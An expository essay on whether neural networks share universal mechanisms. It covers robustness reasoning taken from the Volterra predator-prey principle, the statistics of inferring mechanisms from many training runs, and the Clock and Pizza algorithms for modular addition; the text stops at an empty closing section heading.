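# Robust learned solutions as evidence for universal mechanisms in neural networks

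## What the question asks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an automatic procedure runs the network on examples and gradually changes the weights to improve its outputs. Nobody chooses how the trained network gets its answers, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by examining its internal parts. A mechanism is the set of internal parts, and the interactions between them, that produces a given behaviour.

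Researchers in this field often train many networks on one task, vary the size and training settings, find that a single algorithm describes all of the networks, and conclude that networks in general share a mechanism. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reasoned this way in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. They trained networks of two designs, with one to four layers, on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock face). They concluded that all of these networks carry out one "abstract algorithm", a template of steps that several different implementations can satisfy. Earlier researchers had reported several different algorithms in networks trained on the same task. Either they missed what the networks have in common, or the newer description leaves out how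 the networks differ, or, quite possibly, some of both.

### Neurons, layers and settings

The smallest working part of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the one before it as input. The plainest arrangement is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. With one hidden layer it turns an input vector $h$ into

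$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that the transformer is the main object of study because it is the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token's position has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every component reads from this stream and adds its output back into it. MLP blocks work on each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on and brings over a mixture of their contents in proportion to those weights. At the end, the network gives every possible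 next token a score, called its logit, and a higher logit means a more probable token.

Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training starts. They include the width and depth of the network, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and weight decay, which continually pulls the weights towards zero. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that having so many hyperparameters is a nuisance to scientists as well as engineers, since any of them may confound an experiment. Even with every hyperparameter fixed, two training runs differ if they use different seeds, the numbers that determine the random starting weights and the order of the training data.

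### A task with a known circuit

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task, which they call indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. On 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple procedure can solve the task: find all the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

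Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that accounts for most of this behavior. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. In this circuit, duplicate-token heads detect, at the second "John", that the name has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (the S stands for subject) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers instead attend to the other name and copy it to the output.

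Two basic tests support an account like this. One is ablation, which means switching a part off and seeing what the network can no longer do. Switching a part off requires choosing a replacement for its output, and zero is an arbitrary choice because later parts may rely on the usual average. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing heads gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences of the same grammatical form that contained three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name appeared twice and keeps whatever the sentences have in common.

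Patching means running the network on one input while replacing the activations of one part with its activations from another input. If we replace one head's activations on the John-and-Mary sentence with its activations on a sentence with three random names, and the preference for "Mary" collapses, the head was carrying something the task needs. Wang and colleagues patched only chosen routes between components, which let them trace the circuit backwards from the output. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large direct effect. Patching three of them hurt performance, and Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. Patching two others strengthened the preference for the right name, because those heads lower the score of whichever name they attend to.

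The case also shows how such tests can mislead. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, other heads that normally do no copying took over, so the ablated network no longer worked quite like the one they had set out to explain. Their circuit is a well-supported but incomplete account of one network, since it failed the hardest of the checks they devised for it. Studying that network alone cannot show whether a second GPT-2 small, trained from another seed, would have the same kinds of heads performing the same functions.

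### The universality hypothesis

People who expect the answer to be yes hold some version of the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar internal features and circuits. A feature here is something in a network's activations that tracks a property of the input, such as a curve in an image.

An early experimental source for the idea is *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015). They trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. The four scored almost identically, between 58.65% and 58.84%, and Li and colleagues asked whether they were also alike inside. For each neuron in one network, they found the neuron in another whose activations correlated with it most closely over the same images. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated almost perfectly and the worst at only about 0.3, and deeper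 layers generally matched less well. So some features appeared reliably and others did not. Li and colleagues also found groups of neurons that represented the same information in two networks but divided it differently among their members, so the networks matched there when compared by group but not by single neuron.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) extended the idea from features to circuits. The last of their three deliberately speculative claims is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had seen neurons that detect curves, and others that detect boundaries between coarse and fine detail, in four families of vision network, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also doubted that correlation could establish the claim, since a fur detector and a detector of dogs' bodies will respond to many of the same pictures and still be different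 features. They thought better evidence would come from characterising several features properly, finding the same features in many models, and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them each time.

The answer affects much of how researchers should study neural networks. Olah and colleagues compare interpretability to cell biology, which would hardly make sense as a general field if every species had its own organelles and proteins. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, but if it mostly failed, they would have to concentrate on a few models that matter to society and start again whenever those changed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends the argument to small models. Researchers take apart tiny networks by hand because large ones are too big for it, and the findings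 carry over to large networks only if some form of universality holds. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) warns that if small models can solve one task with wholly unrelated circuits, a large language model might hold many such circuits for the same task at once, and finding them all could be combinatorially hard.

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Under the strong form, the same specific features and circuits arise in every network trained in a similar way, while under the weak form, networks share underlying principles but implement them in partly arbitrary ways. Their experiments on small networks that learned to multiply elements of mathematical groups led them to favour the weak form and reject the strong one. Barez and colleagues make much the same distinction and conclude, for the field as a whole, that recurring patterns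 across models support weak universality, but that the case for the strong form relies on similarity measures that recent studies have found fragile.

The weak form is more plausible partly because it is harder to refute. It allows any amount of difference in the details, so someone who finds two networks doing different things can always look for a more general principle that covers both. A claim of weak universality can still be meaningful if it specifies the principle and gives some idea of what a network that violated it would look like. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models trained on program code, criticizes most of the literature for treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. Its own results were mixed, since the ranking of languages by how much circuitry they share was consistent across models but the amount shared was not.

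### Two senses of scale

"Scale" has two meanings in this debate that are easy to confuse. It can mean size, either how many layers or neurons a network has or how large a problem it solves (in modular addition, the number at which the count starts again). It can also mean level of description, from single weights and neurons through groups of neurons to the algorithm of the whole network. McCracken and colleagues vary both size, by training wider and deeper networks on larger problems, and level, by describing what they find in neurons, clusters of neurons and the full network. A result can hold at every size but at only one level of description. For example, twenty networks of different widths might all follow one overall algorithm while no two of them use comparable neurons.

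The usual vocabulary for levels of description comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, and works such as *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) have applied it to artificial networks. Marr's computational level is the problem a system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level is how a physical system realises them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) repeats one of Marr's examples, the cash register. At the computational level, it does arithmetic, which is why the order of the goods does not affect the bill. At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from the right and carry, or work in binary. At the implementation level, the same steps can run on gears or silicon, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) makes this point about algorithms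 generally.

For networks, the two ends of this range are not very interesting. Any two networks that add correctly solve the same problem, so they automatically agree at the computational level. They are very unlikely to agree at the level of individual weights, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the table of weights without changing what the network computes. The claim that networks share a mechanism is therefore informative only between these levels, where the answer can depend on which differences the researcher ignores. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the feature directions of two networks trained from different seeds match after one network's activation space is rotated to align with the other's, but not without the rotation. Whether the two have learned "the same features" then depends on whether a rotation counts as a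 difference.

McCracken and colleagues explain their choice of level with the example of breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of linked points. It visits all the neighbours of the starting point, then all the neighbours of those, and so on. One programmer may store the points still to visit in a queue and another in a linked list. Both programs are breadth-first search, even though their compiled machine code can differ a great deal.

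The example can be taken further. Programmers often build a queue out of a linked list, so even that contrast exists at one level of description but not at the next. Replacing the queue with a stack, which returns the newest item instead of the oldest, looks like the same sort of change, but it produces a different algorithm, depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before trying the others. Both versions eventually reach every reachable point, but only the breadth-first one is sure to reach each point by a shortest route. Describing both as "a procedure that visits every reachable point" would be correct but would leave out this difference, which matters to anyone who needs short routes.

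### Two risks

The inference from many networks to networks in general can therefore go wrong in two separate ways.

The networks examined may not represent the population the claim is about, which is usually much larger and may include every network trained on the task, even at sizes and settings nobody has tried. McCracken and colleagues fault earlier work on modular addition for relying on representative networks from a few seeds. In language models the seed alone can matter. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of small GPT-style transformers, up to 50 for each configuration, and measured how closely each attention head in one copy matched its best counterpart in the same layer of the others. They used the cosine similarity of the heads' attention patterns, on which identical patterns score 1. In an eight-layer model the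 average best match was about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads score above zero, and 0.70 does not mean that the heads are 70% alike. The middle layers diverged more in deeper models, and training with a different form of weight decay made heads considerably more stable. Samples trained under different recipes could therefore suggest different levels of agreement. The largest of these models had 124 million parameters, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to the much bigger models now in use.

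The other risk is that the description may be so coarse that it fits every network and hides real differences between them. Bali and colleagues' results depend on what they measure. Across the same retrained copies, the residual stream was much more stable than the attention heads that write into it. A researcher who measured only the stream would report more agreement than one who measured only the heads, even if both measured correctly.

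The two risks need separate remedies. Training a thousand more networks will not reveal a difference that the chosen description cannot express, and describing ten networks in perfect detail does not show whether other networks work the same way.

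## When surviving many variations supports a general claim

Ecologists and philosophers of science have argued for decades about how much agreement across many models supports a general claim. They use the term robustness analysis for checking whether a result survives changes to the model that produced it. Their standard example is the Volterra principle, which holds that a pesticide harmful to both a predator and its prey will raise the number of prey relative to predators.

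### The Volterra principle

The principle began with fish. Fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, and the catch statistics showed predators becoming more common relative to their prey. When fishing recovered after the war, the proportions shifted back. The mathematician Vito Volterra showed how this could happen, using two equations for the number of prey, $x$, and the number of predators, $y$:

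$$\frac{dx}{dt} = rx - axy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = bxy - my.$$

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two numbers change. Prey multiply at rate $r$ without predators, and predators die off at rate $m$ without prey. Encounters between the two are proportional to $xy$, and they remove prey at rate $a$ and add predators at rate $b$.

In this model both populations rise and fall endlessly. Over one full cycle the number of prey returns to where it started, so the prey's growth rate per head, $r - ay$, must average zero, which makes the average number of predators $r/a$. By the same reasoning, the average number of prey is $m/b$. The average number of predators therefore depends on how fast the prey breed, and the average number of prey on how fast the predators die. A pesticide, like fishing, lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so predators become scarcer and prey more common. If $r$ is 0.4,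 $m$ is 0.8, and $a$ and $b$ are both 0.01, the averages are 40 predators and 80 prey. If a pesticide lowers $r$ to 0.3 and raises $m$ to 0.9, they become 30 predators and 90 prey.

The model is very unrealistic. Its prey would multiply forever without predators, and its predators never get full. The result might come from these simplifications and not apply to real fish. For doubts like this, the biologist Richard Levins recommended treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways (*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, 1966). If they all lead to a similar result, that result probably does not depend on the details of any one model.

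The philosopher Michael Weisberg applied this method to Volterra's result in 2006. He derived it again from a model in which crowding slows the prey's growth and from another in which each predator can eat only a limited amount, as *The Volterra Principle Generalized* (2017) recounts. In *The Robust Volterra Principle* (2008), Weisberg and Reisman added two simulations that follow individual animals instead of population totals. They distinguished parameter robustness (the result survives changes to numbers such as $r$ and $m$), structural robustness (it survives new causal factors, such as crowding) and representational robustness (it survives a change of mathematical framework, such as from equations to simulated animals). They concluded that the Volterra principle has all three.

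### Agreement from a shared assumption

Agreement of this kind looks impressive because independent errors rarely coincide. Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, describes a calculation by the philosopher William Wimsatt. If $n$ methods are each independently wrong with probability $p$, the chance that all of them are wrong is $p^n$. Five independent methods that are each wrong one time in five would all be wrong only about once in 3,000.

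Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, pointed out that the models in Levins's method cannot be independent, because the method requires them to share an assumption. They also objected that if every model is unrealistic, agreement among them does not show that the result is true of nature. According to *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, Levins answered that the method was meant to help find the scope and limits of a result, not to replace observation.

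Levins's original paper contained an example of misleading agreement between models, on the claim that a species with a higher natural growth rate will have a smaller average population. This follows from a standard equation for one species with limited resources, and another biologist had derived it from a many-species version of Volterra's equations. Levins traced both results to an unintended feature of the mathematics, in which the same number sets how fast a population grows and how fast it crashes. Adding some extra predation to the simpler model can reverse the result, so Levins classed it as fragile even though two rather different models agreed on it.

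The Volterra principle has a shared assumption of its own. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* replaces the separate models with a general one:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r f(x)\,x - p(x)\,y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = p(x)\,y - my.$$

Here $f(x)$ describes how the prey's growth per head depends on how many prey there are, and $p(x)$ is the number of prey each predator catches. The proof assumes that $f$ never rises as prey become more numerous and that $p$ always does. At the point where both populations hold steady, $p(x)$ equals $m$, and the ratio of predators to prey is

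$$\frac{y}{x} = \frac{r f(x)}{m}.$$

A pesticide lowers $r$ and raises $m$. The steady number of prey rises, so $f(x)$ falls or stays the same. Each of these changes either lowers the ratio or leaves it unchanged. Weisberg's models with crowding and with limited appetites agree because both are special cases of this model.

The general model also shows where the principle can fail. If prey breed faster per head when there are more of them, $f$ rises, and a steep enough rise outweighs the effect of the pesticide. In the numerical example above, growth per head would need to be more than 1.5 times as high at 90 prey as at 80. *The Volterra Principle Generalized* considers rising growth realistic over a limited range, particularly when prey are scarce. It concludes that Weisberg and Reisman's wording of the principle is incorrect, because their wording requires only that more predators mean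 fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. A researcher could have tested any number of variants with new kinds of crowding or appetite without finding this exception, because $f$ would not have risen in any of them.

### Variations that could have exposed a rival

Schupbach agrees that the models are not independent but thinks independence is the wrong requirement. The main example is Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid, which the botanist Robert Brown noticed in 1827 in the pollen of one plant. Brown saw the same motion in pollen of other shapes, which counted against the first pollen's unusual shape as the cause. Powdered minerals moved too, including a fragment of the Sphinx, which counted against the idea that something alive in the pollen was responsible. Later experimenters changed the liquid, the container and the lighting. The physicist Jean Perrin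 eventually concluded, in line with Einstein's 1905 theory, that the motion must come from movements within the liquid.

Most of these experiments were nearly identical, so a hidden fault that spoiled one would probably have spoiled the next. They were still good evidence, because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. On Schupbach's account, a variation adds support when the favoured explanation leads us to expect the same result again and a rival leads us to expect a different one. How much support it adds depends on how plausible the rival was and how well the rival fitted the earlier evidence. Suppose that after a first round of results a researcher gives the favoured explanation a probability of 60%, one rival 30% and everything else 10%. A test that eliminates the rival without changing the relative probabilities of the others raises the favoured explanation to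 60/70, or about 86%. If the rival had started at only 2%, and everything else at 38%, the same test would raise the favoured explanation to only about 61%.

Twenty training runs that differ only in their seeds can rule out a lucky starting point as the source of the mechanism, but not weight decay if all twenty used the same amount of it. A single run without weight decay would test that explanation better than another hundred seeds.

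In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) accepts Schupbach's account for some experiments but argues that it often fails for models. Brown's experiments and Perrin's explanation were both about real particles, whereas agreement among ecological models is a fact about equations. The behaviour of real fish can explain that agreement only if we add that the models are all reliable, and not by luck. This is hard to maintain when the models make incompatible assumptions. If the incompatibility matters to the result, at most one of the models can be reliable for the right reason. If it does not matter, the models were bound to agree, and running the second one tested nothing. Harris compares this to a detective questioning people who have all committed to giving the same answer. Harris still thinks agreement can sometimes be informative. If exactly one person in a room saw a murder and everybody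 there independently names the same suspect, the detective has learned something, although Schupbach's account does not explain why.

When a claim is about trained networks of the kind examined, each network is a real instance, like one of Brown's powders. But when researchers use tiny networks to learn about large language models, the tiny networks are models in Harris's sense, and their agreement with one another does not show that they resemble the large ones.

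### What twenty agreeing runs establish

Suppose a researcher trains 20 networks from independent random seeds and finds the same mechanism in every one. If a fraction $q$ of all networks trained this way were exceptions, the chance of seeing none in 20 would be $(1-q)^{20}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14.$$

So exceptions may still make up as much as 14% of the population, at 95% confidence. After three runs without an exception, the limit would be 63%, and lowering it to 1% takes 299 such runs.

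The limit applies only to the population that the researcher sampled. If all 20 networks had the same width, the result extends to other widths only if there is a separate reason to think that width makes no difference. Five runs at each of four widths give a limit of 14% for the four widths together, but 45% for any single width. The runs must also be independent, so 20 snapshots from one training run do not count as 20 runs. A sample of published language models can have a milder form of the same problem if several share a design or training data.

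### How much a good fit is worth

The sampling calculation assumes that the researcher would recognise an exception on seeing one. A very broad description can make that impossible. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, shows how much this matters. In terms of odds, it is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{fit} \mid \text{shared mechanism})}{P(\text{fit} \mid \text{several mechanisms})}.$$

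The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a description is certain to fit if the networks share a mechanism. If it would also fit with probability 0.95 when they use several different mechanisms, a good fit multiplies the odds of a shared mechanism by 1/0.95, or about 1.05, which raises a starting probability of 50% to 51%. If the description would fit with probability only 0.2 under several mechanisms, a good fit multiplies the odds by 5 and raises the probability from 50% to 83%.

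Testing more networks does not reliably make up for a description loose enough to cover several mechanisms. If 20 fits were independent and each multiplied the odds by 1.05, together they would multiply the odds by about 2.7. But a loose description will tend to fit all 20 networks for the same reason, so the later fits add almost nothing. It is usually more useful to find out how likely the description is to fit a network that uses a different mechanism, for example by applying it to networks that are known to work differently.

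A vaguer claim survives more variation because it excludes less. "The average number of predators is $r/a$" is false if the prey are subject to crowding. "A pesticide lowers the ratio of predators to prey" holds with crowding, but not with every kind of prey growth. "A pesticide affects the two populations" would survive nearly any variation, but it would not help anyone decide whether to spray. Researchers can likewise give up precision for generality when they broaden a hypothesis to cover exceptions, as when work on modular addition extended an account based on cosets (evenly spaced sets of numbers) to "approximate cosets".

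Levins described how general models lose information. Ecologists sum up many features of an environment in a single quantity such as "uncertainty". A habitat may be uncertain because conditions change over time, because it is patchy or because it produces little food, and all three can have similar effects on the species that live there. The general quantity makes a general theorem possible, but nobody can tell from it which of the three is responsible. Levins therefore thought that general models needed more specific ones to fill in the lost information.

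An abstract claim can still have content, though. The general predator-prey model covers far more cases than Volterra's original, but a prey population whose growth per head rises steeply with its numbers would still be a counterexample. A claim of weak universality also needs to specify what would count as a counterexample.

### Choosing the level after seeing the results

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes five principles for inferring a network's mechanism from observations of it. The first concerns how abstract to be. Under it, the choice of what to study (neurons, circuits, or patterns across many neurons) is a hypothesis, because researchers tend to assume that a network is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. The middle three cover whether the network uses the information found inside it, what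 job each part does, and how those jobs depend on one another.

The fifth principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions such as different seeds, and then to reconsider the initial level of analysis. The parts that seemed natural at first may be specific to one network, while something more abstract is stable. Hu and colleagues give the example of sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into separate features. Retraining an autoencoder can produce different individual features, but together they still span much the same subspace of activations, a regularity that researchers would miss if they looked only at single features.

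Moving to coarser descriptions until the differences between networks disappear is a good way to find candidate mechanisms, but a riskier way to confirm them. Networks that do the same task perfectly always agree at the coarsest level, so this method will find agreement whether or not they share a mechanism. That agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it is not evidence for a shared mechanism.

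A much shorter search can weaken the evidence nearly as much. Suppose the researcher tried ten descriptions like the one above, each with a 0.2 chance of fitting under several mechanisms, and reported the one that fitted. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one would fit is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 0.89. The likelihood ratio drops from 5 to about 1.12, even though the published description is as specific as before.

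Hu and colleagues offer some protection against this. They ask researchers to define the behaviour precisely enough to settle what kind of organisation an explanation has to capture, and to check the levels next to the one they favour. That should at least stop researchers from falling back on "all of these networks add correctly". But Hu and colleagues give no rule for choosing the level before seeing the results, and their method depends on being able to revise it. The results that led a researcher to choose a level cannot also independently test that level.

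One answer is to fix the level of description in advance. Before training or examining new networks, the researcher writes down the description, how to measure fit and what would count as an exception. A researcher with 20 networks could use ten to choose the level and keep ten aside to test it. The smaller test set gives weaker evidence, since finding no exceptions in ten networks is compatible with an exception rate of up to 26%, compared with 14% for all 20. Fixing the level in advance also doesn't help if the description is too broad, because a description that fits 95% of the time under several mechanisms is no more informative when it is chosen beforehand.

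The other answer is to test a new prediction that played no part in choosing the level and would probably fail if the mechanisms differed. Hu and colleagues already recommend something similar in their third principle, under which researchers state what operation a part performs and work out which later quantities should change when they disturb it and which should not. For networks that add on a clock face, someone who proposes a shared algorithm might predict that a particular change to a new network's activations will move its answer forward by exactly three, which we would have no reason to expect just because the network adds correctly.

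## Modular addition and the Clock and Pizza circuits

The best-known counterexample to universality comes from modular addition, one of the simplest tasks researchers give to neural networks. The network receives two whole numbers, $a$ and $b$, and has to output $(a+b) \bmod n$, the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by $n$. With $n = 12$, as on a clock face, 10 + 4 gives 2. Each number is a separate token, so an untrained network has no information about which numbers are larger. There are only $n^2$ possible inputs, so a researcher can run a trained network on all of them.

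Networks trained on this task often come to represent each number as a point on a circle. A circle of frequency $f$ puts the number $a$ at

$$\mathbf{E}_a = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi f a}{n},\ \sin\frac{2\pi f a}{n}\right).$$

With $f = 1$ the numbers run round the circle in order, and with $f = 2$ each number is two places on from the one before. If $n$ is prime, every frequency from 1 to $n-1$ gives each number its own place. Frequencies $f$ and $n-f$ give mirror images, so $n = 59$ allows 29 different circles. Adding two numbers amounts to adding their angles, and because angles a full turn apart mark the same point, the sum is automatically reduced modulo $n$. Language models can use such circles too. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that specialise in sums modulo 2 or modulo 5.

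### The Clock adds angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with $n = 113$ on 30% of the possible pairs. It memorised those pairs quickly, but took around 10,000 passes through the data to get the other pairs right, a delay known as grokking. They then worked out how the trained network gets its answers. Writing $w$ for $2\pi f/n$, the network places $a$ and $b$ on a circle and combines them using the school identities

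$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb.$$

These are the coordinates of the point at the summed angle. The network compares that point with the position of each possible answer $c$, which gives $c$ the logit

$$\cos w(a+b-c).$$

This equals 1 for the right answer and less for every other answer. With only one circle, the gap is very small. When $n = 59$ and $f = 1$, the numbers on either side of the right answer score 0.994. Different frequencies place different numbers next to the right answer, so a network can widen the gap by adding the scores from several circles. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the right answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores above 1.94.

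Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five frequencies. A weighted sum of the five matching cosines explained 95% of the variance in its logits. Removing any one of the five from the logits greatly increased the network's loss, the measure of its error, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

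### The Pizza averages points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the Clock and asked whether it was the only one. They trained two one-layer transformers with $n = 59$, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gives both numbers the same weight. The Clock needs products such as $\cos wa \cos wb$. Ordinary attention can compute them because its weights depend on the input and multiply the values it carries over, whereas constant attention can only add those values.

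The second network nevertheless learned the task perfectly. Zhong and colleagues found that it takes the average of the two points, which by another school identity is

$$\frac{\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the lines for different answers divide the disc into slices like a pizza's. To find the right slice, the network has to double the midpoint's angle and ignore which side of the centre it lies on. Absolute values do both jobs, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and two ReLUs make an absolute value. The resulting logit is

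$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w(a+b-c).$$

This is the Clock's logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are. With $n = 59$ and $f = 1$ again, the questions 55 + 55 and 40 + 11 both have the answer 51. The sum of the two embedded points has length $2|\cos(\pi(a-b)/59)|$, which is 2 for the first question and about 0.05 for the second, whose points are almost opposite each other. The Clock's output has length 1 for both. In the Pizza, the right answer's logit exceeds its neighbours' by about 0.006 for the first question and about 0.00015 for the second, so a little noise can make the second answer wrong.

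More circles also help with this. On a circle of frequency 17, the sum of the points for 40 and 11 has length 0.87. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network, it got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular values of $a-b$. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. The ordinary network reached 100% with three circles, and with only one, its accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. On single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

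### Switching from one to the other

Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers in between the two designs. They replaced each table of attention weights $M$ with

$$\alpha M + (1-\alpha) J,$$

where $J$ is a table of ones and $\alpha$, the attention rate, runs from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). To sort the results automatically, they used two measures.

Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in $\mathbf{E}_a$ and in $\mathbf{E}_b$. It is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, averaged over 100 random combinations of inputs and output. If a network uses only the sum of the two points, moving either one has the same effect and the score is 1. In the Clock, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The constant-attention network scored 0.99 and the ordinary one 0.33.

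Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on $a-b$. It is the logit's standard deviation among pairs $(a, b)$ with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. Zhong and colleagues treat scores below about 0.4 as typical of the Pizza.

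As the attention rate rose, networks switched from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks switched at a higher attention rate, possibly because extra width strengthens the linear layers more than attention. Some networks fell between the two, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that these run the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

Zhong and colleagues included in this comparison only networks whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles, which were 34% of the one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks had embeddings along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and they left these for future study. Their finding that networks learn the Clock or the Pizza is therefore based on a minority of the networks they trained, though the test for circles was strict and some of the excluded networks may have worked in much the same way.

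Researchers took the result as a counterexample to universality because changing one setting changed the algorithm, even though the networks had the same data and perfect accuracy. McCracken and colleagues write that the hypothesis "appeared untenable" by this point. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, still describes the Clock and the Pizza as qualitatively different mechanisms. The result is strong evidence against strong universality, at least if two networks with different attention count as trained in a similar way. It is less of a problem for weak universality, since both algorithms put numbers on several circles and favour the answer that maximises the same cosine.

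### One kind of neuron, two shapes

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues reply in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* that the Clock and the Pizza were never distinct. They make the fuller case in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (ICLR 2026).

Their argument starts from the simple neuron, whose input before the ReLU is

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi f a}{n} + \phi_L\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi f b}{n} + \phi_R\right).$$

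Both cosines have the same frequency. The phases $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ set which values of $a$ and $b$ excite the neuron most. In McCracken and colleagues' definition, the neuron's output weights also follow a cosine of that frequency, with a phase that combines the other two. Simple neurons are the building blocks of what they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. This description is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' second-degree polynomials, which they fitted to activations after the ReLU. The ReLU creates products of cosines, much as squaring $\cos x + \cos y$ does.

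A frequency cluster is the set of all neurons in a layer that share a frequency. The group finds each neuron's dominant frequency by recording its input for every pair $(a,b)$ and applying a Fourier transform. For each pair, the inputs to all the neurons in a cluster are the coordinates of one point. With $n = 59$ there are 3,481 points, and the group asks what shape they form.

Their theorem gives the answer for two cases. Write $x$ and $y$ for the angles of $a$ and $b$ on the circle. If each neuron's two phases are equal, its input becomes

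$$(\cos x + \cos y)\cos\phi - (\sin x + \sin y)\sin\phi.$$

The cluster then depends on only two quantities, $\cos x + \cos y$ and $\sin x + \sin y$, which are the coordinates of $\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b$, so the points lie in a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the two phases are instead independent and spread evenly round the circle, the cluster depends on $\cos x$, $\sin x$, $\cos y$ and $\sin y$ separately. The points then form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, where $a$ gives the position one way round and $b$ the other.

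The two cases also produce different logits. With equal phases, the input to each neuron contains the factor $\cos(w(a-b)/2)$, and the ReLU's output scales with the absolute value of that factor. Averaging over many neurons with evenly spread phases and matching output weights gives the Pizza formula for the logit, up to a constant. With independent phases, the same average is a constant times $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which is the Clock formula. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with independent phases gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network gets wider. A network can therefore produce the Clock's pattern of logits with simple neurons and no attention.

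Other researchers have found both cases in trained networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that add the embeddings of the two numbers before the first layer of neurons. Each neuron in that layer has a single input phase, and its output phase is twice that phase. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), each input has its own weights, the two input phases are independent and evenly spread, and the output phase is their sum.

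### Comparing hundreds of networks

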